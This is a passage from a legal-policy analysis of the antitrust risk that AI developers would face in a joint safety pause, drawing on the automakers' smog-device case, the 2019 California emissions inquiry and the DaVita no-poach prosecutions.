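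### How the carmakers shared their smog research

In early 1951, Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, showed that gasoline vapors react with other gases in sunlight to form smog. The carmakers had denied that cars contributed to air pollution. When Haagen-Smit's theory became generally accepted, they handed the problem to their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members built 99% of the country's cars, trucks and buses.

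The fullest account of what followed is a confidential Justice Department memorandum that Phil Burton, a California congressman, published in the Congressional Record (1971). It summarizes testimony and company documents from the grand jury. The carmakers never answered it at trial, and some of the witnesses worked for firms that had hoped to sell them devices. But much of the evidence consists of the carmakers' own letters and minutes.

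The carmakers had little commercial reason to clean up exhaust. A smog-control device raised the price of a car without improving its speed or looks. According to an internal General Motors letter, the company could hope for a return on such work only if legislation required the devices.

In 1955 the companies signed an agreement to share patents. Each let the others use its patents on certain kinds of pollution control without paying royalties. If one bought a patent from an outsider for more than $300, the others could use it by paying a fair share of the cost. If an outside inventor licensed a device to one company, the others could license it at the same royalty.

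These terms weakened the incentive to invent. A company that developed a better device could not keep it from its rivals, so companies that did nothing would not fall behind. Outside inventors also had less to gain. One grand juror asked whether an inventor who accepted ten cents per device from the first company could ever get more from the second. The association's patent manager, William Scherer, agreed that ten cents would be the ceiling, though he pointed out that the inventor would sell many more devices.

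Companies often share patents lawfully, but the staff thought the carmakers had used this agreement to reach three further understandings: no company would advertise its own solution in competition with the others, all would announce a new device on the same date, and all would install it on an agreed date. In 1958 one of the association's committees wrote that no company should expect to gain an advantage "by being the first, or claiming to be the first". When asked whether one company would hold back a device until all the others were ready, Scherer answered that there was "such an understanding among the companies."

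The smog case is the closest precedent for a joint halt because the automakers agreed on dates. AI developers who paused together would also be promising that none would move ahead until all could, and their stated reason would be similar. In 1955 a Chrysler vice president told an audience that his fiercely competitive industry was cooperating on smog because the public interest was at stake.

### How long the agreement delayed the devices

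Some of an engine's fumes leak past the pistons into the crankcase, the housing around the crankshaft. About a quarter of a car's pollutants escaped this way. In 1959 General Motors found that a simple valve, used in military vehicles since before the Second World War, could prevent this. The patent agreement did not cover the valve, so General Motors could have installed it first and advertised that. Instead, the companies extended the agreement to cover the valve and put it on their 1961 models, but only in California.

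In January 1961, a committee of the association's engineers polled the companies on installing the valve nationwide in 1962 models. American Motors and Studebaker-Packard were willing, but neither went ahead. That June the association asked every company for reasons not to make the valve standard. A General Motors engineer observed that it was "specifically looking for problems that will justify a negative decision". The companies installed the valve nationwide on 1963 models, after Senator Maurine Neuberger had warned them to expect legislation if they did not act.

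Exhaust fumes were a bigger problem, which Chrysler could partly solve with a set of engine adjustments it called the Cleaner Air Package. In October 1961 a manager at the chemical company Du Pont asked Charles Heinen, the engineer in charge of Chrysler's smog work, why Chrysler did not seek California's approval for the package. By the manager's account, Heinen replied that the rest of the industry would punish Chrysler severely. Chrysler applied anyway two years later, and in 1964 it delivered about 1,000 cars with the package to Los Angeles County. Ford responded by offering the county cars with its own exhaust device for 1965.

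In March 1964 the association tried to restore unity among its members by announcing that they aimed to meet California's exhaust limits on their 1967 models. Chrysler went along, and one of its representatives told Ford that the company wanted to cooperate again. But Ford's president, Arjay Miller, wrote on the report of that conversation that Chrysler was playing the others "as suckers" by taking the favorable publicity and the sales while giving up nothing.

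California law required carmakers to install exhaust controls within a year of the state's approving two suitable devices. In June 1964 the state approved four, all from outside firms. This forced the carmakers to act, and by August they had promised to put their own systems on 1966 models. A Ford memorandum from June shows that the company had been preparing for 1966 all along, while recommending that 1967 "remain our public posture."

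The best-documented delay is therefore fairly short. The valve reached most of the country at least a year later than it could have, and the carmakers failed to win the extra year they wanted for exhaust controls. The staff also argued that research on other pollutants had moved slowly for more than a decade. That is plausible but harder to prove, since no one knows how fast the companies would have worked as rivals. The Chrysler episode is the best evidence on that question, because one defector was enough to make Ford produce a device it had been holding back.

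### Why the Justice Department did not indict the carmakers

The published text largely supports Burton's statement that the memorandum recommended criminal charges. It proposes General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the association as defendants, names seven smaller companies as co-conspirators, and refers to "the date of the indictment". It also says the staff had selected some officials to charge as individuals, although their names do not appear.

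However, the memorandum never compares a criminal case with a civil one. It assumes there will be an indictment and sets out the evidence, so the staff's reasons for wanting one can only be inferred. The staff had written proof of coordination over many years, and signs that the companies knew the legal risk. In 1954, a Ford supervisor reported that the association was studying "some difficulty concerned with antitrust action". In 1965, when the government was already investigating, the writer of an unsigned note advised against dropping the patent agreement just then.

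The staff did explain why they rejected one possible charge, that the carmakers had agreed to boycott devices from outside firms. The carmakers' own systems compared well with the outside devices on cost and performance, so each company had good reason to prefer its own. The staff also investigated a rumor that General Motors had ordered 25% more valves from a supplier, TRW, in return for TRW slowing work on its smog device. Sales records showed that the orders rose about 19% in 1960, roughly in line with the growth in the industry's car sales. The staff found no evidence that General Motors had pressured TRW. Their care in checking these allegations makes their other findings more credible.

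The Department filed its civil suit on January 10, 1969, ten days before President Johnson left office. The memorandum predates that decision and does not explain it. When Judge Curtis approved the settlement in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), he wrote that the government's case rested on "a novel and unadjudicated theory" and that knowledgeable people disagreed about who would win. He was explaining why a settlement served the public better than a trial, not why prosecutors had declined to indict. But the same doubts may help explain that choice, since they would have been even more serious in a criminal case.

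The decision also fits the exceptions that Pate listed decades later for unsettled law and truly novel issues. His exception for confusion might have applied too, because, as Time reported when the Department sued, the federal government had encouraged the carmakers to work together on pollution.

Critics suspected favoritism. According to *Mother Jones* (2000), the grand jury foreman, Martin Walsbren, was furious. He complained to the *Los Angeles Times* that the settlement revealed only part of what the jurors had heard, and said he might go to jail if he disclosed the rest. *Mother Jones* called the outcome a sellout to the industry's lawyers, led by Lloyd Cutler. The memorandum shows that the staff expected an indictment and that their superiors chose a civil suit, but it contains no evidence about lobbying, so the claim that influence made the difference remains an inference.

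The court entered the settlement as a consent decree on October 29, 1969. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. The decree barred them from exchanging confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). Curtis thought the decree gave the government nearly everything it could have won at trial.

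This is the most encouraging of the older cases for AI developers. The carmakers had delayed equipment that protected people's health, partly in secret, and the Department's staff had company documents and sworn testimony to prove it. In January 1967, motor vehicles still produced about 85% of the air pollution in Los Angeles County. The Department chose a civil suit on those facts, so it would have trouble explaining why a public agreement to prevent a catastrophe deserved an indictment.

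But one outgoing administration made that choice, at a time when the crime was still a misdemeanor. Because the companies never went to trial, no court decided whether an agreement to slow research violates Section 1, and prosecutors would still face a novel question today. Unlike their predecessors, they could point to the 1969 complaint to show that the Department has long considered such agreements illegal.

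The Division was willing to prosecute carmakers despite their power and respectability. Within a few years, it had criminally charged General Motors and Ford with conspiring to fix the prices of cars sold to fleets, as Judge Feikens recounted in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1974). By contrast, it had brought a civil suit over the agreement on the pace of a technology.

### The 2019 agreement with California

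In 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen reached a preliminary deal with California to follow the state's greenhouse gas limits. The Trump administration was preparing to loosen the federal limits. The president criticized the deal on Twitter, and the Division opened an investigation the next day, August 22, according to Axios' *DOJ whistleblower to allege political interference in antitrust probes* (2020).

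John Elias, a career lawyer in the Division, made the timing public. He said that the Division's political leadership had told staff to open the investigation that same day. *Testimony of John W. Elias* (2020) explains that he had reported the matter to the Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, and appeared before the House Judiciary Committee under subpoena. According to The Hill's *DOJ whistleblower cites Trump tweets as impetus for California emissions probe*, he said the matter came from the Division's policy staff, who do not normally handle enforcement. He thought a decision to investigate a $630 billion market should have taken time and care, particularly when the companies would have legal defenses. Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2020) quotes him as saying the inquiry "did not appear to be in good faith".

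Before Elias testified, Makan Delrahim, then head of the Division, had given Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island written answers to questions about the inquiry. In a letter of June 9, Whitehouse (2020) called the answers insufficient. Stephen Boyd, another assistant attorney general, sent him a supplement ten days later. After Elias's appearance, Whitehouse wrote to the inspector general that the testimony had confirmed his suspicion that Delrahim and Boyd had not told the full story.

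Elias's account is strong evidence of the timing but weaker evidence of the motive. He relied partly on what colleagues had told him, and officials could have read the president's posts and then decided for themselves that the deal was worth examining. An antitrust lawyer might reasonably ask whether four competitors that accept the same limit on their products at once have also agreed with one another, though that question did not require an answer within a day.

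The Division had abandoned the inquiry by the time Elias testified. It was probably civil throughout, since no grand jury or threat of criminal charges has come to light.

Elias also described ten investigations of cannabis industry mergers that the Division had opened since March 2019. The companies had small market shares, and he said the mergers did not meet the usual criteria for an investigation. He attributed the investigations to Attorney General William Barr's dislike of cannabis, according to a summary by the law firm Nixon Peabody (2020). Like the automaker inquiry, these investigations did not lead to any cases.

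If Elias was right, disapproval from a president or attorney general can be enough to start an antitrust inquiry, even when career staff see no basis for one. President Trump has said he opposes slowing AI. If he publicly attacked a particular pause agreement, the developers would probably face questions from the Division within days, and private encouragement from other officials might not help them much.

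Political leaders would find it much harder to bring about a prosecution than an investigation. They can order staff to open a file, but they need evidence and a legal theory to obtain an indictment, and they have to persuade a trial jury to convict. The 2019 inquiry failed at a much earlier stage. That is only limited comfort for AI developers, because the Division had a weak case. The four carmakers could still build and sell as many cars as they liked, while developers who agreed to a halt would be promising one another not to make a product.

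### How a joint halt compares with the two agreements

| | Smog devices, 1955 to 1969 | California limits, 2019 | Joint halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on safety | Delayed equipment that protected health | Limited emissions | Would delay models that might be dangerous |
| Openness | Public about cooperation, secret about dates | Public | Public in form C, partly secret in form D |
| Government's role | Washington encouraged joint research | California was the other party | None so far |
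| Companies' gain | Avoided the cost of devices and the risk that a rival would install them first | Probably more predictable rules | Lower training costs and less pressure from rivals |

Of the differences between a halt and the smog agreement, the safety motive would win developers the most sympathy. After the engineers' case, a judge would probably not accept safety as a justification, but it could affect how officials and jurors saw the agreement. Prosecutors in the smog case could have pointed to millions of people breathing dirty air. In a case over a halt, the obvious victims would be customers waiting for better software, although the government could also argue that the models developers held back would have sped up medical research.

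Government involvement might protect developers better than their motives would. Under a doctrine from the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *Parker v. Brown*, the Sherman Act does not apply to a policy that a state itself imposes. Private companies can share this immunity if the state clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises what they do. The four carmakers could have raised this defense, although a voluntary deal fits the doctrine less well than a regulation does.

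AI developers could try something similar. For example, California could pass a law letting a state agency order pauses after failed safety tests, and each developer could deal with the agency separately. This would resemble form B, with a state agency in place of the private auditor. The developers would have a much better defense than if they had signed a contract with each other. But the 2019 inquiry shows that a state's participation does not prevent the Division from investigating, especially when the state and the president disagree about the policy.

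A pause looks more like the smog agreement in what the companies would gain, because they would save money on work that competition would otherwise force them to do. But AI developers would also give up sales of new models, whereas the carmakers expected to earn nothing from a pollution device.

The smog case also bears on how developers should handle safety research during a pause. Sharing every new safety technique free of charge would probably be lawful on its own. The carmakers' mistake was to also agree that none of them would use a discovery before the others were ready. A developer that finds a way to make its models safer should remain free to use it at once and to advertise that it has done so.

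### What an inquiry costs without a charge

An investigation can seriously harm companies even if prosecutors never file charges. The smog grand jury produced at least 57 volumes of testimony and some 600 exhibits. Under an order all the parties accepted, the Justice Department kept this material, and people suing the companies for damages could seek it by subpoena if they showed good cause. Burton then put the memorandum in the public record, including its quotations from the companies' private letters.

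States, cities and counties with their own claims asked Curtis to reject the consent decree or add an admission of liability. They did so because, under the Clayton Act, a private plaintiff can use a judgment the government wins at trial as initial proof of a violation, but can't use a consent decree entered before any testimony that way. Curtis refused both requests, so the plaintiffs had to prove their own cases.

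Fifteen states then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to let them sue the carmakers there directly (*Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint*, 1970). The Court sent them to the lower courts in 1972. Twenty-two states were among the plaintiffs by June 1976, when a court dismissed the consolidated suits, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). The companies had avoided indictment but spent about seven more years in litigation.

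The decree lasted even longer. In 1981 the Justice Department and the carmakers agreed not to renew it. The court approved that agreement but then set aside its approval because they had not followed the required procedures. The court entered a *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) the following November, thirteen years after the original decree.

AI developers would face similar consequences, some of them sooner. The subscribers who sued the leading developers in September 2026 would want any documents a federal inquiry turned up. A civil decree could also restrict cooperation long after a pause ended. If it were as broad as the carmakers' decree, it might bar developers from exchanging confidential safety research, even if a later administration wanted them to share it.

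An inquiry would first weaken the pause itself, and might end it even if the Division never decided whether the pause was a crime. Each company pauses because it expects the others to, and a demand for documents would give every company's lawyers a reason to recommend leaving. A company that left early could also ask for leniency in exchange for evidence against the rest.

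## DaVita and the other labor-market prosecutions

Neither inquiry into automakers led to a criminal charge. Over the past decade, though, the Antitrust Division has criminally prosecuted employers for no-poach agreements, in which they promise not to recruit or hire each other's workers, and wage-fixing agreements, in which they jointly set pay. It used to challenge both only in civil court. The Division lost most of these trials, including the best known, against the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive, Kent Thiry. A prosecution over a joint pause would also be the first of its kind, so lawyers on both sides would study why the Division lost.

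### The warning of October 2016

Before 2016, employers who made a no-poach agreement risked a lawsuit and a court order. In 2010 the Justice Department sued six technology companies, including Google, Apple and Intel, over promises not to cold-call each other's engineers. The companies settled, and the Department brought no criminal charges.

In October 2016 the Department and the FTC issued guidance for human resources staff, in which they wrote that the Department "intends to proceed criminally against naked wage-fixing or no-poaching agreements" (quoted in Edgeworth Economics, *The Evolution of DOJ's Views on No-Poach Litigation*, 2016). They reasoned that such agreements eliminate competition as surely as agreements to fix prices or divide customers. The word "naked" limited the warning to agreements that were not ancillary to a genuine joint project.

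According to Vinson & Elkins' *DOJ's Aggressive Pursuit of 'No Poachers'*, the agencies described a no-poach agreement as market allocation in which employers divide up workers instead of customers, rather than adding a new offense to price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation. Prosecutors could similarly fit a joint halt into an existing category by calling it an output restriction. Their position would be weaker, because the Division's recent lists of crimes always include market allocation but omit output restrictions.

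In 2018 the Division brought a civil suit against two makers of railway equipment, Knorr-Bremse and Wabtec. It explained that it had not brought criminal charges because the companies had ended their no-poach agreements before the 2016 announcement. It obtained its first wage-fixing indictment in December 2020, against the owner of a Texas company that supplied physical therapists. A month later it obtained its first no-poach indictment, against Surgical Care Affiliates, which runs outpatient surgery centers. The indictment of DaVita and Thiry followed in July 2021.

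This history is mildly encouraging for AI developers. When the Division decided to treat a familiar kind of agreement as a crime, it said so publicly and then took more than four years to charge anyone. It has announced nothing similar about safety pauses. But a warning can come after an agreement has already begun. DaVita's alleged arrangement with Surgical Care Affiliates began in early 2012, long before the guidance, and continued for nine months after it. If the Division announced that it would prosecute joint halts, developers already in one would have to end it promptly or risk prosecution.

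### What DaVita allegedly agreed with three other companies

Thiry led DaVita until 2019. His former colleagues ran three other health care companies, and prosecutors accused him of using those friendships to keep recruiters away from DaVita's staff. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021), which expanded the July charges, alleged three conspiracies. It named only Surgical Care Affiliates, but the other two companies were identifiable by the time of the trial, as Salvatore reported in *Ex-DaVita CEO's 'Feelings' Drove No-Poach Crimes, DOJ Says* (2022).

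| Other company | Alleged period | Employees covered | Who promised not to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical Care Affiliates | February 2012 to July 2017 | Senior staff | Both companies |
| Radiology Partners | November 2013 to June 2019 | All DaVita staff | Radiology Partners |
| Hazel Health | April 2017 to June 2019 | All DaVita staff | Hazel Health |

Under the alleged agreements, the companies promised not to approach DaVita's employees, but hiring them was not banned outright. An employee who approached one of the companies generally had to tell a boss at DaVita before it would consider the application. That rule could strongly deter people from applying, because someone who told a manager about wanting to leave and then got no offer might be stuck working for a resentful one.

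The government had plenty of written evidence. In November 2013 the head of Radiology Partners sent Thiry a list of "ground rules" for dealing with DaVita employees. In 2016 a Surgical Care Affiliates employee asked about a "gentlemen's agreement" on poaching, and an executive confirmed it. In 2017 the head of Hazel Health asked a former colleague to suggest recruits, but ruled out current employees of DaVita's pharmacy business because he had "Promised Kent!"

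Because so much was in writing, the central question at trial was whether the agreements were of a criminal kind. That would probably also be the central question in a prosecution over a signed halt (form C), because the developers could hardly deny signing it.

### The ruling that let the case go to trial

DaVita and Thiry asked the judge to throw out the charges. Their *Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss* (2021) said that the government was bringing criminal charges over non-solicitation agreements for the first time in the Sherman Act's 130 years. It argued that due process did not allow prosecutors to try out a new theory in a criminal case.

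Judge R. Brooke Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado refused to dismiss the case on January 28, 2022. His *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2022) explains the per se rule in steps. A court first asks whether the conduct fits a category that courts already condemn automatically. If it does not, the court must decide whether to create a new category. In either case, the court must also find that the restraint is naked before it applies the rule.

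Jackson thought the indictment described market allocation, an old category, carried out by a new method. He relied on a 1988 case about two agencies that booked films for movie theaters and had agreed not to solicit each other's clients. Those agencies also argued that no court had considered a promise not to solicit. The appeals court answered that the promise was plainly a way of dividing customers. Jackson conceded that no earlier case was perfectly analogous to DaVita's, but he wrote that new methods of suppressing competition "will have to be prosecuted for a first time."

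He gave a similar answer to the complaint about fair warning. According to Clifford Chance's *Federal Court Holds No-Poach Agreement Can Constitute Criminal Violation of Sherman Act* (2022), Jackson held that the defendants knew or should have known that the law forbids allocating a market, even if their way of doing it was novel. The firm called the decision the first in a criminal case to hold that a no-poach agreement could be illegal per se.

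The ruling would hurt AI developers whose only defense was that their conduct was new. Prosecutors could argue that a joint pause restricts output and that limiting training is merely a new way to do so. A judge who reasoned as Jackson did could let the charge go to trial without an earlier case about AI or safety pauses.

But Jackson attached a condition that later hurt the prosecution. He noted that some no-hire agreements do not allocate a market, and he declined to create a new category that would condemn them all. Besides proving the existence and terms of the agreements, the government would therefore have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendants made them for the purpose of allocating the market for employees.

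### What the jurors had to find

Two months later, Jackson explained what that condition meant in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Resolving Disputes on Proposed Jury Instructions* (2022). Prosecutors wanted to tell jurors that the crime was a conspiracy "to allocate employees." Judges had used similarly short wording in trials about dividing customers. Jackson insisted on "allocate the market for employees" because this was among the first prosecutions of its kind and he did not want to accidentally expand the existing category.

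The lawyers also disagreed about how much competition an agreement has to eliminate, and the defendants said all of it. Jackson chose a middle standard: the agreement had to end "meaningful competition." The defendants could not escape conviction by showing that a few exceptional people had changed jobs, but an agreement that only made recruiting slower or more awkward would not be enough to convict. The government did not have to define the market precisely or prove that the companies had divided all of it.

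Like Kanne in the lysine appeal, Jackson read *Gypsum* as requiring both an intent to join the conspiracy and an intent to further its ends. He used this distinction to decide whether jurors could hear about good results of the agreements, such as raises and promotions for employees who told their managers they were looking elsewhere. The defense could use those results to suggest that the agreements had a purpose other than allocating a market, but not to justify an agreement that did allocate one.

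An innocent purpose would not clear the defendants if they also had an illegal one. Prosecutors gave the example, which Jackson found illuminating, of a parent who conspires to rob a bank to feed starving children. Whatever the reason for the robbery, the conspirators still intend to rob the bank. In a first draft of the instruction, Jackson wrote that jurors were not to decide whether a conspiracy had good intentions or good results.

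Safety would be the AI developers' equivalent of the starving children. Under an instruction like Jackson's, they could present evidence that they feared a catastrophe, but jurors could still convict if ending competition was another purpose of the halt. To show that purpose, prosecutors could cite the frequent argument by supporters of a pause that developers must stop racing one another, which would sound to them much like a call to end meaningful competition.

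The developers might not get even this instruction. The Department of Justice's *United States' Response to Notice of Judgments of Acquittal* (2022), a filing in a related civil case, argued that Jackson had made a legal error and quoted him telling the defendants that he had thrown them "a lifeline." It also cited decisions from eleven federal appeals courts that do not require proof of a specific intent to restrain trade in a per se case. These courts include the Tenth Circuit, whose decisions bind Jackson, and the Ninth, which covers California, where several frontier developers are headquartered.

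Jackson could reply that he had required only an intent to do the specific thing that made the agreement illegal per se, not an intent to restrain trade. The government cannot appeal an acquittal, so no higher court reviewed his instruction. The disagreement therefore remains open, and other judges can adopt the instruction or ignore it.

### The trial in Denver

At the trial in April 2022, a recruiter from Surgical Care Affiliates testified that companies fill 80% to 90% of executive jobs by approaching candidates. Prosecutors argued that a promise not to approach anyone therefore closed off most of the ways an executive could move. They had to admit that some employees had moved anyway, but they told the jurors that a conspiracy need not work perfectly to be a crime.

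The prosecutors' best example of an affected employee was Elliot Holder, a former senior analyst at DaVita. In 2016 he seemed close to an offer from Radiology Partners when the company told him he would have to notify his bosses first. He withdrew because he was afraid of losing both jobs. The defense argued that Holder, the only alleged victim who testified, was not a victim at all, since he kept getting promotions at DaVita and later moved to another company.

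The defense's most important evidence concerned other employers. DaVita's *Defendants' Response to the Court's Proposed Market Allocation Jury Instruction* (2022) quotes the testimony of Andrew Hayek, who had led Surgical Care Affiliates. He said his company recruited from many others, and a slide presentation listed 560 of them. If a DaVita executive had hundreds of possible employers, losing easy access to one might not matter much.

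Jackson was inclined to limit that argument and proposed telling the jurors that the market for the first count consisted of jobs at the two companies, and that other employers were "not the market that is the subject of this case." The defendants protested that this would make the jurors ignore the competition they had just heard about. The Department of Justice's *United States' Reply to Defendants' Response* (2022) supported Jackson's wording. Under the final instructions, which the Department later quoted, the jurors could convict only if they found that the agreements "sought to end meaningful competition for the services of the affected employees."

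The choice of market would matter at least as much in a trial over a halt. If the market were defined as competition among the participants to train larger models, an agreement to stop would end that competition completely. A broader market might include existing models, smaller new ones, and products from foreign companies that had not joined. The developers could then show that customers still had plenty of choice.

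The defense called one witness, the economist Pierre Cremieux. According to Jackson's summary of his report in the *Reporter's Transcript* (2022) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, the share of DaVita's senior executives who left each year rose from 4% to between 7% and 8% over the period Cremieux studied. The national rate stayed at 8% to 9%. The DaVita executives' median pay was 50% above a national benchmark before the alleged conspiracy, 52% above it during the conspiracy and 45% above it afterward. Cremieux would have expected fewer departures and lower pay if DaVita had divided the market.

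At a hearing on whether he could testify, Cremieux acknowledged under questioning that he had not shown that DaVita and the benchmark followed the same trend before the alleged conspiracy. This weakens his analysis, because departures might have risen even faster without the agreements. Jackson had trouble following the technical argument, and jurors may have too, though they did question Cremieux about his methods and findings (Smith, 2022, *DaVita, former CEO urge jury to deliberate on question of intent*).

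In his closing argument, DaVita's lawyer Jack Dodds conceded that some of the conduct was "pushy" and "obnoxious" but said that none of it was meant to end meaningful competition. "Not slowing it down. Not making it harder," he told the jurors, as Salvatore reported. Thiry's lawyer, Juanita Brooks, attacked the government's witnesses, most of whom had immunity or leniency agreements. She reminded the jurors that the Department could revoke those agreements if it found serious problems with the testimony. Nobody from Hazel Health testified, so an FBI agent had presented that part of the case mainly through emails and texts.

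During deliberations, the jurors asked for a definition of "meaningful competition," according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Prosecutions in Employment Related Antitrust Suits Fall Flat*. On April 15, they found DaVita and Thiry not guilty on all counts (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, *Courtroom Minutes*, 2022).

The acquittals did not protect the companies from civil claims. Employees were already suing over the alleged agreements, and five months after the acquittals a judge in Chicago let their case proceed. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth, DaVita, Tenet Units Lose Bid to End No-Poach Case* (2022) reported that she found it plausible that the companies had joined a single conspiracy. AI executives acquitted in a criminal trial could likewise face civil claims for triple damages.

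### How business reasons reached the jury

DaVita's lawyers could not argue that the agreements were reasonable, but they got much of the benefit of that argument by presenting the facts that would have supported it as evidence of what Thiry and the others intended.

Dodds told the jurors that the notice rule was partly meant to increase competition. A manager who learned that a valued employee was looking elsewhere could offer more money or a better role. That purpose could not excuse an agreement to allocate a market, but a juror who believed Dodds's explanation might doubt that Thiry wanted to allocate anything.

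Openness also helped the defense. The companies told recruiters about the rule and explained it in writing to affected applicants. An outside recruiter testified that he had no idea the agreements might be legally questionable. Dodds asked what the executives could have been thinking years earlier if a professional recruiter was still confused. Prosecutors used the companies' open communications as exhibits, but jurors may hesitate to see a criminal conspiracy in something people discussed so freely.

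DaVita employees kept moving to other companies, including some that had promised not to approach them. This was probably the most persuasive fact, because it bore directly on the question the judge had asked.

AI developers would have the first two advantages and probably lack the third. They would announce a halt publicly, and its safety purpose would be obvious from its terms. But the inspections in form C would be meant to ensure that nobody trained above the limit. The defense could point to continued competition in that activity only if the inspections failed, and then the halt would achieve little. A looser arrangement would look better to a jury. Developers who agreed to spend an extra two months testing each new model could say, as Dodds did, that they had only slowed competition.

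### The other labor cases

The day before the DaVita verdict, a jury in Texas decided the first wage-fixing trial. The defendants were Neeraj Jindal, who owned the physical therapy staffing company, and John Rodgers, who had worked for it. Judge Amos Mazzant had already ruled that wage fixing is a form of price fixing by buyers and therefore illegal per se, according to National Law Review's *Despite Defense Verdicts in Healthcare Wage-Fixing Suits, Feds Remain Resolute*. The Division sent that ruling to Jackson while he was considering DaVita's motion to dismiss. The jury still acquitted both men of the antitrust charge.

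The table gives the outcomes of the other cases. For the Texas and Maine trials, the last column gives the main defense, because juries do not explain their verdicts.

| Case | Alleged agreement | Outcome | Reason or main defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jindal*, Texas | Lower pay for physical therapists | April 2022: both men acquitted of wage fixing, Jindal convicted of obstruction | The defense denied that the companies had reached an agreement |
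| *VDA OC*, Nevada | No poaching of school nurses and no raises for them | October 2022: the company pleaded guilty | It admitted the agreement and paid $134,000 in fines and restitution |
| *Manahe*, Maine | Common pay for home care workers and no hiring of each other's staff | March 2023: jury acquitted four managers | The defense said the talks never produced a final agreement |
| *Patel*, Connecticut | No poaching among aerospace engineering companies | April 2023: judge acquitted six defendants after the government's case | The companies had kept hiring from each other under many exceptions |
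| *Surgical Care Affiliates*, Texas | No poaching, including the alleged agreement with DaVita | November 2023: charges dropped before trial | The Division had lost *DaVita* and *Patel* on the same theory |
| *Lopez*, Nevada | A cap on home nurses' pay | April 2025: jury convicted Eduardo Lopez | Trial evidence showed a three-year conspiracy to hold down pay |

Jackson's jury instructions do not explain all of these losses. Jenner & Block considered the Texas jury's instructions legally correct, and that jury acquitted too. In Texas and Maine, the defendants disputed that there was an agreement. In *DaVita* and *Patel*, the agreement was fairly clear, but the government failed to prove that the agreement allocated a market. A case over a signed halt would be more like *DaVita* and *Patel*, because the signatures would prove the agreement.

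*Patel* may be the more useful precedent for developers, because the judge acquitted the defendants himself instead of leaving the case to the jury. He concluded that no reasonable juror could find that the agreement had ended meaningful competition when so many engineers had moved between the companies. The government cannot appeal that kind of acquittal either. A judge in a pause case could do the same if the developers' agreement had wide exceptions, such as for medical research or models for the government.

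The Division has a no-poach conviction only because VDA OC pleaded guilty. A company facing a modest fine may prefer to plead guilty. Executives who face prison are more likely to fight the charges, and jurors may be more reluctant to convict them. JD Supra's *ME trial reminiscent of DaVita anti-poaching case that also ended in acquittal* cites a legal expert who suggested this reluctance could explain the acquittals.

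### Convictions for obstruction and fraud

The jury acquitted Jindal of the main charge but convicted him of a felony for obstructing the FTC's investigation into his company's pay practices. Prosecutors can bring an obstruction charge without relying on the per se rule or proving that the underlying agreement was illegal.

Lopez also faced fraud charges because he sold his staffing company for more than $10 million while the Division was investigating it and hid the investigation from the buyer. The jury convicted him on one count of wage-fixing and five of wire fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Home Health Agency Executive of Fixing Wages*. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for a Sherman Act violation.

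On November 21, 2025, the court sentenced Lopez to 40 months in prison, fined him $550,000, and ordered him to pay the buyer about $2.5 million and forfeit nearly $10.5 million from the sale. The Department of Justice's *White-Collar Executive Incarcerated for Fixing Nurse Wages and Fraud* does not mention an appeal. It also does not divide the prison term between the two crimes, so the sentence is a poor measure of what a judge would impose for an antitrust violation alone.

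For AI executives, these charges may be a more realistic danger than the antitrust charge. They could sign a lawful pause and then commit a crime by deleting messages about it or misleading investigators. AI companies also raise money often. If one sold shares while hiding a criminal investigation from the buyers, prosecutors might have a fraud case much easier to explain to a jury than an antitrust argument about output.

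### The chicken executives

Jurors' doubts about a new kind of crime may not fully explain the acquittals, because the Division also had trouble around the same time prosecuting one of the oldest kinds. It accused ten executives and employees of chicken producers of fixing prices and rigging bids to restaurant chains and other large buyers. The trial began in Denver in October 2021, in the same federal court that heard *DaVita*.

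The first jury could not reach a verdict. Prosecutors tried all ten defendants again in early 2022, and the second jury could not agree either. The Division then dropped the charges against five and tried the other five a third time. The jury acquitted all five in July 2022. Pilgrim's Pride, which had employed several of the ten, had already pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $100 million.

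The judge gave the jurors no instruction like Jackson's that helped the defense, and nobody disputed that price fixing was a crime. The defendants said that they had gathered information about competitors and then set their own prices. The government relied heavily on phone records and a cooperating witness, but it could not persuade all twelve jurors that the contacts amounted to an agreement.

An earlier acquittal shows that a business explanation can help even in a price-fixing trial. In 2018, a New York jury acquitted three currency traders. WilmerHale's *During a Difficult Week for the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division* credits evidence that the traders' conduct had a procompetitive purpose and was common in the industry. The firm represented both DaVita and one of the traders, so it had reason to praise the strategy. But its account fits the Denver trial, where jurors also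 heard about business purposes and acquitted.

The chicken cases would help AI developers less than they first appear to, because a signed halt would give prosecutors the proof of agreement they lacked in those trials. The cases still show that the Division cannot count on a conviction just because a judge applies the per se rule. They also show that the Division is persistent, since after two hung juries it went ahead with a third trial that would take weeks and put its reputation at risk.

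### Whether the losses would deter a case over a pause

Some people who know the Division well thought it should have reconsidered its labor prosecutions in 2022. Ann O'Brien, a former Division official who now defends companies, told HealthLeaders that many defense lawyers had questioned its "fixation" on labor cases and the resources it spent on them. Her clients benefit from fewer prosecutions, but later results supported the criticism. The Division lost in Maine and Connecticut and dropped its case against Surgical Care Affiliates.

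The Division did not give up on the policy. Its leaders pointed out that judges had accepted their legal theory in both Texas and Colorado. In March 2023, eleven months after the DaVita verdict, the Division indicted Lopez. Prosecutors at first charged him only with fixing wages, according to the Department of Justice's *Health Care Staffing Executive Indicted for Fixing Wages of Nurses*, and added the fraud counts later. In January 2025, the Division and the FTC replaced the 2016 guidance with new labor guidelines, which the Department of Justice lists among the Division's achievements.

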